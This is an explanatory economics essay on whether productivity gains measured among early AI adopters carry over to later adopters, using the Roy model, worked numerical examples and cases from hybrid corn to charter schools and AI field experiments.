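# Why productivity gains measured among early AI adopters may shrink under mass adoption

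## Early AI users and what their measured gains describe

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) at work mostly measure people and firms that already use it. They time programmers who write code with an AI assistant, or ask office workers how many hours a chatbot saved them last week, and report the result as a productivity gain, meaning more output per hour. Governments and companies want to know what would happen if everyone used the tools. That depends on whether people who have not yet adopted AI would gain as much as early users, who are not a random sample of the workforce.

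*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* extrapolates from users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to the whole US economy. Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in users' conversations would have taken without help. Claude put the average at about 90 minutes and estimated that its help cut the time by about 80%. Across the economy, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labor productivity growth for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. Anthropic warned that this was not a prediction, since the calculation leaves out the rate of adoption. The Decoder later reported that the company halved the estimate after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. A further caution is that the tasks came from people who had chosen to bring them to Claude. Someone who has never done so might save less time on the same kind of task, or more.

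In a similar British example, over 20,000 officials tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*. A UK government press release tied the findings to a drive for £45 billion in public-sector savings. But the 26-minute average covers only the officials in the trial, so budgeting for the same saving across the whole civil service assumes that the remaining officials resemble them.

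### How many people and firms use AI

The assumption matters because it concerns people who do not yet use AI. In late 2026 there are still many of them, though how many depends on what one counts.

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the figure Goldman Sachs published in December, 25.0% of US establishments. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) puts the figure between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. This measure gives a roofing firm with five employees the same weight as a bank with fifty thousand, and large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the survey down by firm size and shows 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, against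 21.1% among those with five to nine. Comparisons over time need some care because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, and in October 2026 an executive order led it to replace the words "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026. Only 16% used it daily. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reported that 30% were using it a few times a week or more a quarter earlier. A second national survey, whose results the St. Louis Fed publishes, asks only about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports from that survey that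 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026. Although 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week, it assisted only 6.3% of all work hours, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs (12% of all workers used it daily), and 78% of the labor force worked at firms whose executives said the firm had adopted AI. These figures can all be right, because they differ mostly in whether they count firms or workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. Question wording also matters, and executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. Allen treats the 78% as an upper limit on the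 share of workers with access to AI tools at work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI in Census Bureau data only from 18% to 32%.

Who counts as a "later adopter" therefore depends on how adoption is defined. By Gallup's figures, 47% of employees have yet to use AI at work even occasionally, and 84% have yet to use it daily. These groups can also change quickly. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week, at work or elsewhere, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Users also differ greatly in how much time they report saving. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week.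 That group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved, so an average across AI users depends heavily on a few people who may be unlike the typical user, let alone the typical non-user.

### A gain is a difference between two outcomes

A gain here is the difference between a person's or firm's productivity with AI and what it would be over the same period without it. Suppose a worker would produce Y₁ in a given week with the tool and Y₀ without it. Her gain is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both amounts, because she either uses the tool that week or does not, and better record-keeping cannot recover output that was never produced. Every study of AI and productivity therefore has to estimate the missing amount.

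*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) asked users how many extra hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without generative AI. Their answers implied an average saving of 5.4% of work time among users. The average across all workers in 2024 was 1.4%, because about 26% of them used generative AI for their jobs and the rest counted as zero. We can't assume the whole economy would save 5.4% if everyone used it, because the survey didn't ask the other 74% what they would save, and non-users could not have given a useful answer.

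Three averages are in play. The average gain is the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ if everyone in the population used the tool (economists call it the average treatment effect, or ATE). The gain among users is the mean for those who have chosen to use it (the average effect of treatment on the treated, or ATT). The gain among non-users is the mean that the remaining people would get if they started. The first is a weighted mix of the other two:

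average gain = take-up × gain among users + (1 − take-up) × gain among non-users

Studies of early adopters can at best measure how much users gain. Forecasting the effect of mass adoption requires the average gain across users and non-users, and deciding whether to extend a tool to non-users requires an estimate of how much they would gain.

### Two errors and four workers

Suppose an insurer employs four claims handlers. Ana and Ben use an AI assistant, while Carla and Dev do not. The table lists each handler's outcomes with and without the assistant, though no real researcher could see both.

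| Worker | Claims a day without AI | Claims a day with AI | Gain | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 16 | 4 | Yes |
| Ben | 10 | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| Carla | 8 | 9 | 1 | No |
| Dev | 6 | 7 | 1 | No |

Ana and Ben, who use the AI assistant, settle 14 claims a day on average, while Carla and Dev, who don't, settle 7. Ana and Ben would have settled 11 without it, so the assistant accounts for only 3 of the 7 extra claims. A researcher who compares users with non-users could wrongly conclude that AI doubles output. Economists call this error selection on levels, because the people who use the tool would have been more productive anyway.

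Suppose the researcher somehow learns that Ana and Ben would have managed exactly 11 claims a day without AI. She can then correct her estimate perfectly and get a gain of 3, which is the true gain among users. The insurer reads her report, buys licenses for Carla and Dev, and expects 3 more claims a day from each, but gets 1. The average gain across all four workers is 2. The remaining problem is sorting on gains, meaning that workers with larger gains are more likely to adopt AI, or adopt it sooner. Measuring Ana and Ben better cannot remove this problem, because the missing information is about Carla and Dev.

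The size of the second error follows from the formula for the average gain:

gain among users − average gain = (1 − take-up) × (gain among users − gain among non-users)

With half the team using the tool, that is 0.5 × (3 − 1), or 1 claim a day. The multiplier, 0.5 here, falls as more people use the tool. Based on Gallup's figures for US employees, it is now 0.84 if adoption means daily use at work and 0.47 if it means any use.

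The two errors can point in opposite directions. Suppose everyone's output without AI stays the same, but the assistant adds 1 claim a day for Ana and for Ben, 2 for Carla and 4 for Dev. People with larger gains are now less likely to adopt, which is called reverse sorting. The crude comparison gives a gap of 5 claims, far above the average gain of 2. A researcher who perfectly corrected the first error would get 1, and would therefore understate what mass adoption would bring.

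### Computers, pencils and AI users

Economists argued over selection on levels in the 1990s, when the new tool was the desktop computer. Alan Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used a US household survey that asked workers in 1984 and 1989 whether they used a computer on the job. Workers who used one earned 10 to 15% more than workers with similar education and experience who did not. One could read this gap as the return to using a computer.

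John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke (1997), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a very similar wage premium for computer use in German surveys. But workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils also earned large premiums, as did workers who sat down to do their jobs. Almost everyone has a pencil and can use one, so the pencil premium cannot plausibly be a return to pencils. It reflects the kind of person who holds a job that involves writing. DiNardo and Pischke suspected that much of the computer premium did too. They showed that the method would have found a premium whether or not computers raised pay, but they did not show that computers had no effect on pay. Pay is also an imperfect measure of productivity.

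Early AI users may also have been better off before they adopted the technology. Bick, Blandin and Deming modeled their question about generative AI on an older one about computers, and found faster adoption among younger, better educated and better paid workers, as with computers in the 1980s. Men led in the early use of generative AI, however, while women led in that of computers, which spread quickly among secretaries. In *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, Jones (2026) concludes from Gallup's 2026 data that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. The Census Bureau data in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* show a correlation between broader use of AI and better commercial performance, but good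 management could produce that correlation by itself.

The usual remedy is to compare workers with the same occupation, schooling and tasks, but this helps less than one might hope. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their regular tasks they used generative AI for, and found that within most occupations and tasks fewer than half had adopted it. Two analysts can therefore do nearly identical work while only one of them uses the tool. The difference may be skill, curiosity or a permissive boss, which a survey that records job titles will usually miss.

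### What random assignment settles

Random assignment deals with selection on levels because workers don't choose whether they get the tool. Suppose a larger insurer draws lots to decide which 100 of its 200 claims handlers get an AI license. On average, the two groups are equally skilled and equally keen, and would gain equally from the tool. Any later difference in output therefore comes from the licenses, apart from luck in the draw.

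After the lottery, people still choose whether to use AI. Say that 60 of the 100 winners use the assistant and 40 ignore it, while 10 of the 100 losers use a free chatbot instead. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the self-selection that the lottery removed, so the researcher compares all the winners with all the losers, whether or not they used AI. If the winners settle an average of 10 claims a day and the losers 9, the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect, is 1 claim a day. An employer deciding whether to hand out licenses may want exactly this number, but it understates the tool's effect on someone who uses it because it averages in the 40 winners who never opened the program.

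The lottery can also serve as an instrument, which is something that affects productivity only by changing take-up. Winning raised take-up from 10% to 60%. If the extra claim a day came only from those additional 50 users in every hundred, they gained an average of 2 claims a day each (1 ÷ 0.5). This figure would overstate the tool's effect if winning also raised output in another way, for example if winners had received a day's training in claims handling or managers had watched them more closely.

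Even when all of this goes well, the gain of 2 claims applies only to handlers who used AI because they were offered it. The 40 winners who ignored their licenses might gain more or less, and a later, wider rollout would have to win them over. Methods based on marginal treatment effects are used to estimate how gains change from willing to reluctant users. The estimate also depends on who enters the lottery. If the 200 handlers had all signed up for a pilot, it would be a clean estimate for people who sign up for pilots. Whether their colleagues would gain less depends on why the volunteers came forward. One possible explanation is the Roy model, in which people choose whatever pays them more.

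## Why gains would shrink if those with the most to gain adopt first

The British economist A. D. Roy set out the model in *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (1951), using a community whose members either fish or hunt rabbits. Williams (2015) explains in the MIT lecture notes *Self-selection* that Roy thought his contemporaries treated the distribution of incomes as an accident of history. Roy asked what the distribution would look like if people deliberately chose the occupation that suited them.

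Suppose one villager could earn 20 shillings a week from fish or 12 from rabbits, and a neighbor could earn 8 from fish or 10 from rabbits. The villager fishes and the neighbor hunts. The neighbor would lose 2 shillings a week by switching to fishing, even though comparing their incomes, 20 shillings against 10, might suggest that fishing pays twice as well. A third resident who could earn 22 shillings from fish or 25 from rabbits would also hunt, despite being the best fisher of the three. People in the Roy model choose by comparative advantage, meaning how much better they do in one occupation than in the other. Absolute skill does not determine the choice, as Autor (2026) stresses in *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model*.

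When the model is applied to AI, working with AI takes the place of fishing, and working without it takes the place of hunting. A programmer may work so fast unaided that an AI assistant adds little, and so may not use one. Sorting on gains therefore means that early users are the workers AI helps most, who aren't necessarily the best workers.

Using AI also has costs, such as the subscription, the hours spent learning and the time spent checking the output for mistakes. Heckman and Vytlacil (2023), in *Cost Benefit Analysis Using the MTE*, state the Roy model's rule in a form that includes them:

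adopt if the expected gain exceeds the cost

The textbook chapter *Marginal treatment effects* distinguishes a basic Roy model with no cost, an extended one in which everyone faces the same cost, and a generalized one in which costs also differ between people in ways researchers can't observe. The case for shrinking gains is strongest when everyone faces the same cost and knows their own gain. Then only the size of the gain determines who adopts, so every user gains more than any non-user would.

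### Corn, reapers and machine tools

Economists have explained the spread of technologies in much the same way. In the 1930s American farmers began to replace ordinary open-pollinated corn with hybrid seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, found that profit explained much of the difference in when and how fast areas switched. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he reported that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, which is 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. Iowa's farmers started before Alabama's and also took less time to go from 10% to 90% of their corn acreage. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had leveled off at 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were profitable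 only on the better or irrigated land.

This is good evidence that profit affects how a technology spreads, but less direct evidence about who adopts first. Southern farmers adopted late partly because no suitable hybrids were on sale. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, seed companies went first to the places where they expected the largest profits, and good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Griliches also compared areas rather than individual farmers, and he accepted that personality, education or social standing might determine who within an area adopted first.

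For measured gains to shrink in this way, the timing of adoption must depend on the quantity that researchers measure, or on something closely related to it. Most studies of AI measure gains in percentages, which may not differ between early and late adopters even when absolute gains do. In the corn example, Iowa's early adopters gained more bushels an acre than late adopters in poor corn country, but about the same percentage. A researcher could have applied Iowa's 15 to 20% gain elsewhere with little error, but not its gain of nine bushels. Similarly, if AI saved everyone 10% of their working time, highly paid workers would gain the most in dollars and might adopt first, but later adopters would still save 10%.

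In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) criticized Griliches for reasoning about a representative farmer. Farms in the same district differed in acreage, access to credit, family labor and their operators' schooling. David used the term "rational non-adopters" for farmers who could know all about hybrid seed and still be right to decline it.

David had come to this view by studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain, in the Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more labor on farms with more grain. If owning one cost $40 a year and it saved $1 an acre in harvest wages, it would save money overall only on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. At $20 a year, the break-even size would be 20 acres. Farmers with the most grain did buy first. The others followed when relative costs changed and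 the design improved; hearing about the machine had not been enough. In David's model, adoption spreads only as the break-even point falls, so each new group of buyers has less to gain than the last.

Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, call this a rank effect. The most a firm will pay for a new technology depends on how much it would gain from it, so as the price falls, firms with more to gain buy earlier. Some firms may wait even when buying would already pay, because they expect the price to fall further. If a machine costs £100,000 today and will cost £80,000 in a year, and the interest rate is 5%, buying now instead of next year costs an extra £25,000. A firm therefore buys now only if a year's use is worth more than that. Waiting delays adoption, but the firms with the most to gain still adopt first.

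The older explanation is an epidemic model, in which people adopt a technology after hearing about it from someone who already uses it. Late adopters in that model heard about it later, and they may gain as much as anyone. David showed that both models can produce the same S-shaped curve of take-up, so we can't tell from a chart of rising AI use whether later users gain less. Karshenas and Stoneman (1993) tried to separate the explanations using data on computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, and reported strong evidence for rank effects and also for epidemic learning. Firm size was among the main factors that explained the spread of the tools, but the study doesn't establish how much each firm gained from them. Larger firms may well have gained more, but they may also have found it easier to borrow.

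### A worked example with falling costs

A simple example can show how far sorting on gains could mislead a forecaster. In a large workforce, an AI assistant would raise each person's output by between 0 and 20%. The gains are spread evenly over that range, so as many workers would gain about 3% as about 18%, and the average gain is 10%. All the workers produce the same amount without the assistant, know their own gain and face the same cost of using it, also measured as a percentage of output. For someone who produces $1,000 worth of work a week, a cost of 14% means $140 a week in fees, training and checking.

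At a cost of 14, only workers with gains between 14 and 20 adopt. That is 6 points of a 20-point range, so 30% of workers adopt. Their average gain is 17%, which is what a researcher who measures them perfectly will report.

The assistant then becomes cheaper and easier to use, and the cost falls to 4. Everyone with a gain between 4 and 20 now uses it, which is 80% of the workforce. The average gain among users falls from 17 to 12, although nobody's own gain has changed. The original 30% still gain 17 on average, but the 50% who have joined them gain between 4 and 14, with an average of 9.

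Counting non-users as zero, the gain per member of the workforce was 0.30 × 17, or 5.1%, at the high cost. It is now 0.80 × 12, or 9.6%. The assistant's contribution to total output has nearly doubled, while the average user's gain has fallen by almost a third. Users are better off, because their average gain after costs has risen from 3 to 8. But a manager who saw only the fall in the average gain before costs might think that the tool had got worse or that the rollout had gone badly.

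A forecaster who assumed that new users would be like the early ones would have predicted 13.6% (80% of 17%), which is in the right direction but over 40% too high. The table also includes two other costs, one in between and one of zero, at which everybody uses the assistant.

| Cost | Take-up | Gain among users | Gain among those who joined after the cost fell below 14 | Gain per member of the workforce | Forecast from the first users |
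|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30% | 17 | – | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 15 | 12 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 12 | 9 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 7 | 10.0 | 17.0 |

The forecast is too high even for a small expansion. Once 30% of workers have adopted, the next adopter gains just under 14 points, not 17, because a worker on the verge of adopting has a gain about equal to the cost of adopting. Total output also rises more slowly as adoption spreads. Going from 30% to 50% adoption adds 2.4 points, while going from 80% to 100% adds 0.4.

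At a cost of 4, the remaining fifth of the workforce are David's rational non-adopters, because they would gain only 2 on average. An employer who forced the assistant on them would raise output a little but spend twice what the increase was worth. Such people can even have negative gains. Autor teaches a medical example from the work of Amitabh Chandra and Douglas Staiger, in which intensive treatment of heart attacks greatly benefits the most suitable patients and may harm the least suitable.

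The example relies on strong assumptions, and real prices give some reason to doubt them. If a $20 monthly subscription were the only cost of using AI, and everyone followed the adoption rule, then no remaining non-user would gain as much as $20 a month. For someone who produces $1,000 worth of work a week, that is about half a percent. It is hard to believe that every American employee who hasn't used AI at work would gain so little. More plausibly, many of them face costs much larger than the subscription, misjudge their gains, would lose the benefit to their employer, or do not make the decision themselves.

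### How closely willingness follows gains

In the worked example, ranking people by willingness to adopt is the same as ranking them by gain. In real workplaces the two rankings will match less well. Their correlation, written r, measures how well they match. It is 1 if willingness follows gains exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated, and it is negative under reverse sorting. If gains and willingness jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, there is a simple formula:

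gain among users = m + r × s × f(p) / p

Here m is the average gain, s is the standard deviation of gains (how widely they vary), and p is the share of people who adopt. f(p) is the height of the standard normal curve at the adoption cutoff, the point above which a share p of people fall.

The formula can be derived in two steps, which Autor uses to derive the same kind of formula for wages. First, if willingness is scored so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, someone who scores one point higher has, on average, a gain that is r × s higher. Second, the average willingness of the people above the cutoff is f(p)/p, which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio. Multiplying the two gives the amount by which users' average gain exceeds the average gain for everyone.

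At 30% take-up the cutoff is 0.52, the height of the curve there is 0.348, and the ratio is 1.16. At 80% take-up the cutoff is −0.84, the height is 0.280, and the ratio is 0.35. The ratio approaches zero as take-up approaches 100%, because users then make up nearly the whole population. The results below assume an average gain of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, which is close to the spread in the worked example.

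| | Gain among users at 30% take-up | Gain among users at 80% take-up | Gain among newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| r = 0.3 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 |

Users' average gain falls by nearly 5 points as take-up widens if sorting is perfect, and by about 1.5 if the correlation is 0.3, a drop many studies would struggle to detect. Applying the early figure to the whole workforce would overstate the average gain by 7 points in the first case and by 2 in the second. People who disagree about whether AI's gains will shrink may therefore disagree only about how strongly adopters sort on gains. The spread of gains matters as much as the correlation because the formula multiplies the two, so even perfect sorting would have little effect if everyone gained about the same.

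We cannot tell from a single study of early users how strongly gains are correlated with early adoption. A measured gain of 12.1% at 30% take-up fits an average gain of 10% across all potential users with a correlation of 0.3, or equally well an average gain of 5.1% with a correlation of 1.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that gains follow a bell curve. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that most of the model's main implications survive if differences in skill follow some other log-concave distribution, which roughly means one without very long tails. But the size of the fall can change considerably. If the average gain stays at 10 but gains follow an exponential distribution, half of all people gain less than 7 and a few gain a great deal. With perfect sorting, the average gain among users then falls from 22 at 30% take-up to about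 12 at 80%, and the newcomers gain about 6 on average. The survey by Lazer and colleagues, in which a small minority of workers accounted for most of the hours saved, suggests that gains from AI may be lopsided like this. It is only a hint, because some of those workers may save more hours by using AI for more of their work.

### What weakens the link

People act on the gain they expect, and they can be wrong. The Roy model in the lecture slides *Overview* (Heckman, 2023) allows for people who regret their choices once they learn the outcome. If everyone faces the same cost, and nothing else affects the decision, r is just the correlation between expected and actual gains. Its square is the share of the variation in actual gains that expectations account for, so a correlation of 0.3 means that people foresee 9% of the variation. That doesn't seem too pessimistic for a tool they have never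 used, but how well workers foresee their gains from AI is an empirical question.

Poor foresight matters less if people can easily try a technology and give it up. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all of his corn land with hybrid seed the first time. Similarly, an office worker can try a chatbot for a week and stop if it doesn't help. The people who have ever tried AI may then be close to a random sample in how much they gain, while those who still use it every day have mostly found it worthwhile. A study of daily users would need a larger correction than a study of everyone who has tried the tool, even at the same company.

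Fashion also weakens the link between gains and early adoption. Some people adopt AI because their colleagues have, or because they want to look up to date, and some executives buy it because competitors have announced that they use it. If the pull of fashion is unrelated to gains but varies from person to person as much as gains do, r falls from 1 to 0.71. Early users at 30% take-up would then gain 14.9 on average instead of 17. Fashion would have to vary more than three times as much as gains to bring r down to 0.3, so a moderate amount of it would still leave most of the shrinkage.

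Employers who decide for their workers can have a larger effect. An insurer that requires its whole claims department to use an assistant brings in the handlers who gain 1% along with those who gain 20%. Even if every employer judged its own average gain perfectly, differences between colleagues would not affect who adopts. If a tenth of the variance in gains is between employers and the rest is between colleagues, r can be no higher than 0.32. This limit holds only while use is compulsory. If the employer only provides a license, workers decide for themselves whether to use the program, and those with more to gain can again adopt first within the firm.

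Errors and fashions unrelated to gains can bring r down toward zero, but they cannot make it negative. Later adopters would gain more than early ones only if something held back the people with the most to gain, such as costs that rise with the gain.

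## Why gains could hold or rise if cost and access decide who adopts

If the people AI would help most also face the biggest barriers to using it, they will adopt it late, and studies of early users will understate what later users gain. A clerk who struggles with written English might gain more from an AI assistant than anyone else in her office. But her employer may block chatbots for clerical staff, or she may need weeks of training that nobody has offered her.

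High costs for people like her reverse the order of adoption only if costs rise faster than gains. If each extra point of gain came with half a point of extra cost, workers with large gains would still have more left over after costs and would adopt first. If it came with two points of extra cost, they would have less left over and would adopt last. For people who know their own gains, the correlation r between gain and willingness to adopt turns negative when an extra point of gain comes, on average, with more than one extra point of cost.

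When costs are unrelated to gains, the measured gain changes little as adoption spreads. For example, if some workers have AI only because their employer happened to sign a contract with Microsoft, r is close to zero, and early users gain about as much as later ones will.

### The worked example with unequal costs

In the same large workforce as before, gains range evenly from 0 to 20% and average 10%. The cost of using the assistant, again as a percentage of output, is now one-sixth of the square of the worker's percentage gain. Someone who would gain 3% faces a cost of 1.5% and adopts, while someone who would gain 12% faces a cost of 24% and does not. Most of that 24% could stand for things other than money, such as a long course of training or the risk of being caught with a banned tool.

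Gain equals cost at 6%, so only workers who gain between 0 and 6% adopt. They make up 30% of the workforce and gain 3% on average. Even a researcher who measures their gains perfectly will report that the assistant has little effect.

Then the employer approves the tool and pays for training, which cuts everyone's cost by five-eighths. The worker who would gain 12% now faces a cost of 9% and adopts. So does everyone else with a gain below 16%, which brings adoption to 80%. The new adopters make up half of the workforce and gain 11% on average, which raises the average gain among users from 3% to 8%. In the last row of the table, costs have fallen far enough for everyone to adopt.

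| Take-up | Gain among users | Gain among those who joined since the row above | Gain per member of the workforce | Forecast from the first users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | – | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 8 | 11 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 18 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

When costs were equal, the average among users fell from 17 to 12 over the same expansion, and the early figure overstated the average gain by 7 points. Here the early figure understates the average gain by 7 points, even though neither researcher made a mistake and the two workforces had identical gains.

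People are as unlikely to adopt in exact order from smallest gain to largest as in the reverse order. If the correlation between gains and early adoption were −0.3, and gains followed a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 6 points, users would gain 7.9% on average at 30% take-up and 9.4% at 80%. A forecast based on the early users would be about 2 points too low.

Measuring gains in percentages can also produce reverse sorting, even when everyone faces the same cost in dollars. Suppose using an assistant costs $100 a week in fees, training and checking. An analyst who produces $2,000 worth of work a week would gain 6%, or $120, which exceeds the cost, so the analyst adopts. A clerk who produces $800 worth would gain 10%, but that is only $80, so the clerk declines. If the cost falls to $70, the clerk joins, and the average gain among users rises from 6% to 8% even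 though it falls from $120 to $100. This could happen in any AI study that reports percentage gains, if highly paid workers adopt first.

### Maize, child care and charter schools

Economists have found reverse sorting in several settings outside AI. One is maize farming in Kenya, where hybrid seed had been on sale since the 1960s but many farmers still did not plant it. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used a survey that followed just over 1,200 households from 1997 to 2004. Seed sold for the same price across the country, so sellers had little reason to set up in remote areas.

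At least 30% of the households switched between hybrid and ordinary seed over these years. Suri compared the yields of households with different histories of use, and used a model to estimate each group's gains from hybrid seed. Farmers who planted it every year had sizable gains, while those who switched in and out gained about nothing. The largest estimated gains, about 150%, were for a small group who never planted hybrid seed during the survey. They had the lowest yields and lived far from anyone who sold seed or fertilizer.

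The 150% is the least certain of these numbers because the survey never recorded those farmers growing hybrid maize, so Suri used a model to extrapolate from other households. The results also hold mainly when Suri excludes two of the 22 districts that had very high adult mortality. The 150% does not subtract the cost of getting the seed. Suri concludes that after this cost the farmers were mostly right not to adopt, and warns that pushing every farmer to adopt could be very inefficient.

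Gains can also shrink at first and grow later, because the three groups would not all respond to easier access at the same time. If hybrid seed became slightly easier to get, the switchers, who gain nothing from it, would probably be the first to plant it more often, and the average gain among users would fall. The average would rise only if roads or sellers reached the remote farms. A researcher who sees gains fall during a modest expansion therefore can't assume that they will keep falling.

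Reverse sorting was clearer in German child care. In 1992 Germany promised every child a subsidized half-day place from age three. *Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?* (Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 135,906 children in 80 municipalities in Lower Saxony. The share who started at three, and so attended for at least three years, rose from 41% to 67%. Because municipalities opened the new places at different times, the researchers could compare children born a few years apart in the same municipality. Every child sees a pediatrician before starting school, who decides whether the child is ready.

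Starting early lowered the chance of being ready for school by an estimated 5 percentage points for the children who did so, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. For those who did not start early, it would have raised the chance by an estimated 17 points, which is statistically significant. The estimated average effect across all children was an increase of 5.9 points, which is not. An official who looked only at children already attending would have seen no reason to open more places.

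Children from different backgrounds did about equally well if they started child care early, but not if they stayed at home. Without early care, children of immigrant ancestry were about 12 percentage points less likely than other children to be ready for school. Children of immigrant ancestry were also about 20 percentage points less likely to get early care. Parents may have decided whether to enroll their children partly to suit their own jobs, and oversubscribed centers gave priority to working mothers.

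So the people who made the decision were not the people who gained from it. Cornelissen and colleagues think this explains why their result differs from most research on college, where students with more to gain are more likely to enroll. They also cite a Norwegian vocational rehabilitation program, in which caseworkers may have picked the most employable candidates instead of those whom training would help most. A manager who gives the first AI licenses to her best performers could likewise pass over the workers who would gain most. A freelancer who pays for her own subscription and keeps what she earns with it is more like the college student.

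Boston's charter schools are publicly funded but run outside the school district, and they admit students by lottery when they have too many applicants. The lotteries show how much the schools help applicants, but not how much they would help children whose families never apply. To learn about those children, *The Demand for Effective Charter Schools* (Walters, 2014) also uses the distance from each student's home to the schools. A family that applies to a school across town is probably more eager than one that applies to a school nearby, so comparing lottery results for near and distant applicants shows how gains vary with eagerness.

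By eighth grade, charter schools had raised their students' math scores by about 0.5 standard deviations. Walters's model implies that they would have raised the scores of students who didn't attend by over 0.7, about 40% more. About half of this difference came from characteristics in school records, such as poverty and earlier test scores, and half from unrecorded differences in how much families wanted a charter school. When Walters instead used the usual shortcut of reweighting the lottery results to match the recorded characteristics of non-attenders, the difference was 0.035 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Adjusting an AI study for job title and education could similarly miss most of a difference between early and late adopters.

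Walters also simulated what would happen if the city opened more charter schools, assuming the new schools would be as good as the old ones. The average gain among students who attended rose as less keen students enrolled. But with 20 schools, fewer than half of students applied, and many of those with the most to gain didn't. Almost every applicant got in, yet 13% of seats stayed empty.

### Novices gain most, but better-paid workers started early

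Evidence that the same could be true of AI comes from studies that gave workers a tool and compared how much each group gained. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced, in stages, an assistant that suggested replies during chats. The number of problems agents solved per hour rose by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. It barely rose for the best agents, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant's replies were based on the best agents' habits and spread them to the others.

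All those agents did the same job, so we can learn little from them about differences between, say, people who left school at 18 and graduates. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,174 Argentine adults with different levels of education. Each had to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, using a short report with a figure and a table. A random half could use an AI assistant. Access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.83 among people with more, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.55 to 0.14. It also raised AI use by about 70 percentage points in both groups, so heavier use by the less educated does not explain their larger gain.

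Cruces and colleagues list several other experiments with the same pattern. In one, with 758 management consultants, those who started in the lower half improved by about 43% with AI, while those who started in the upper half improved by 17%.

If AI helps weaker workers most, and stronger workers adopt it first, later adopters should gain more. The best evidence on who adopted first comes from *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), which linked a survey of 18,000 people in 11 occupations in Denmark to official registers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. Users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, so the tool can't have caused that difference. A survey by the consultancy BCG, cited in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), found that managers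 used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers.

Many of the Danish workers thought ChatGPT could save them a lot of time, but said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first. In an experiment described in an earlier paper, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Humlum and Vestergaard told a random group of workers what experts thought ChatGPT could do for them, including how much time it could save. These workers changed their beliefs and said they intended to use it more, but few of them did. If low expectations had been the main barrier, adoption should have risen too. Restrictions and missing training fit the result better, though a single survey message is a weak intervention, and people may doubt that an expert's estimate applies to their own job.

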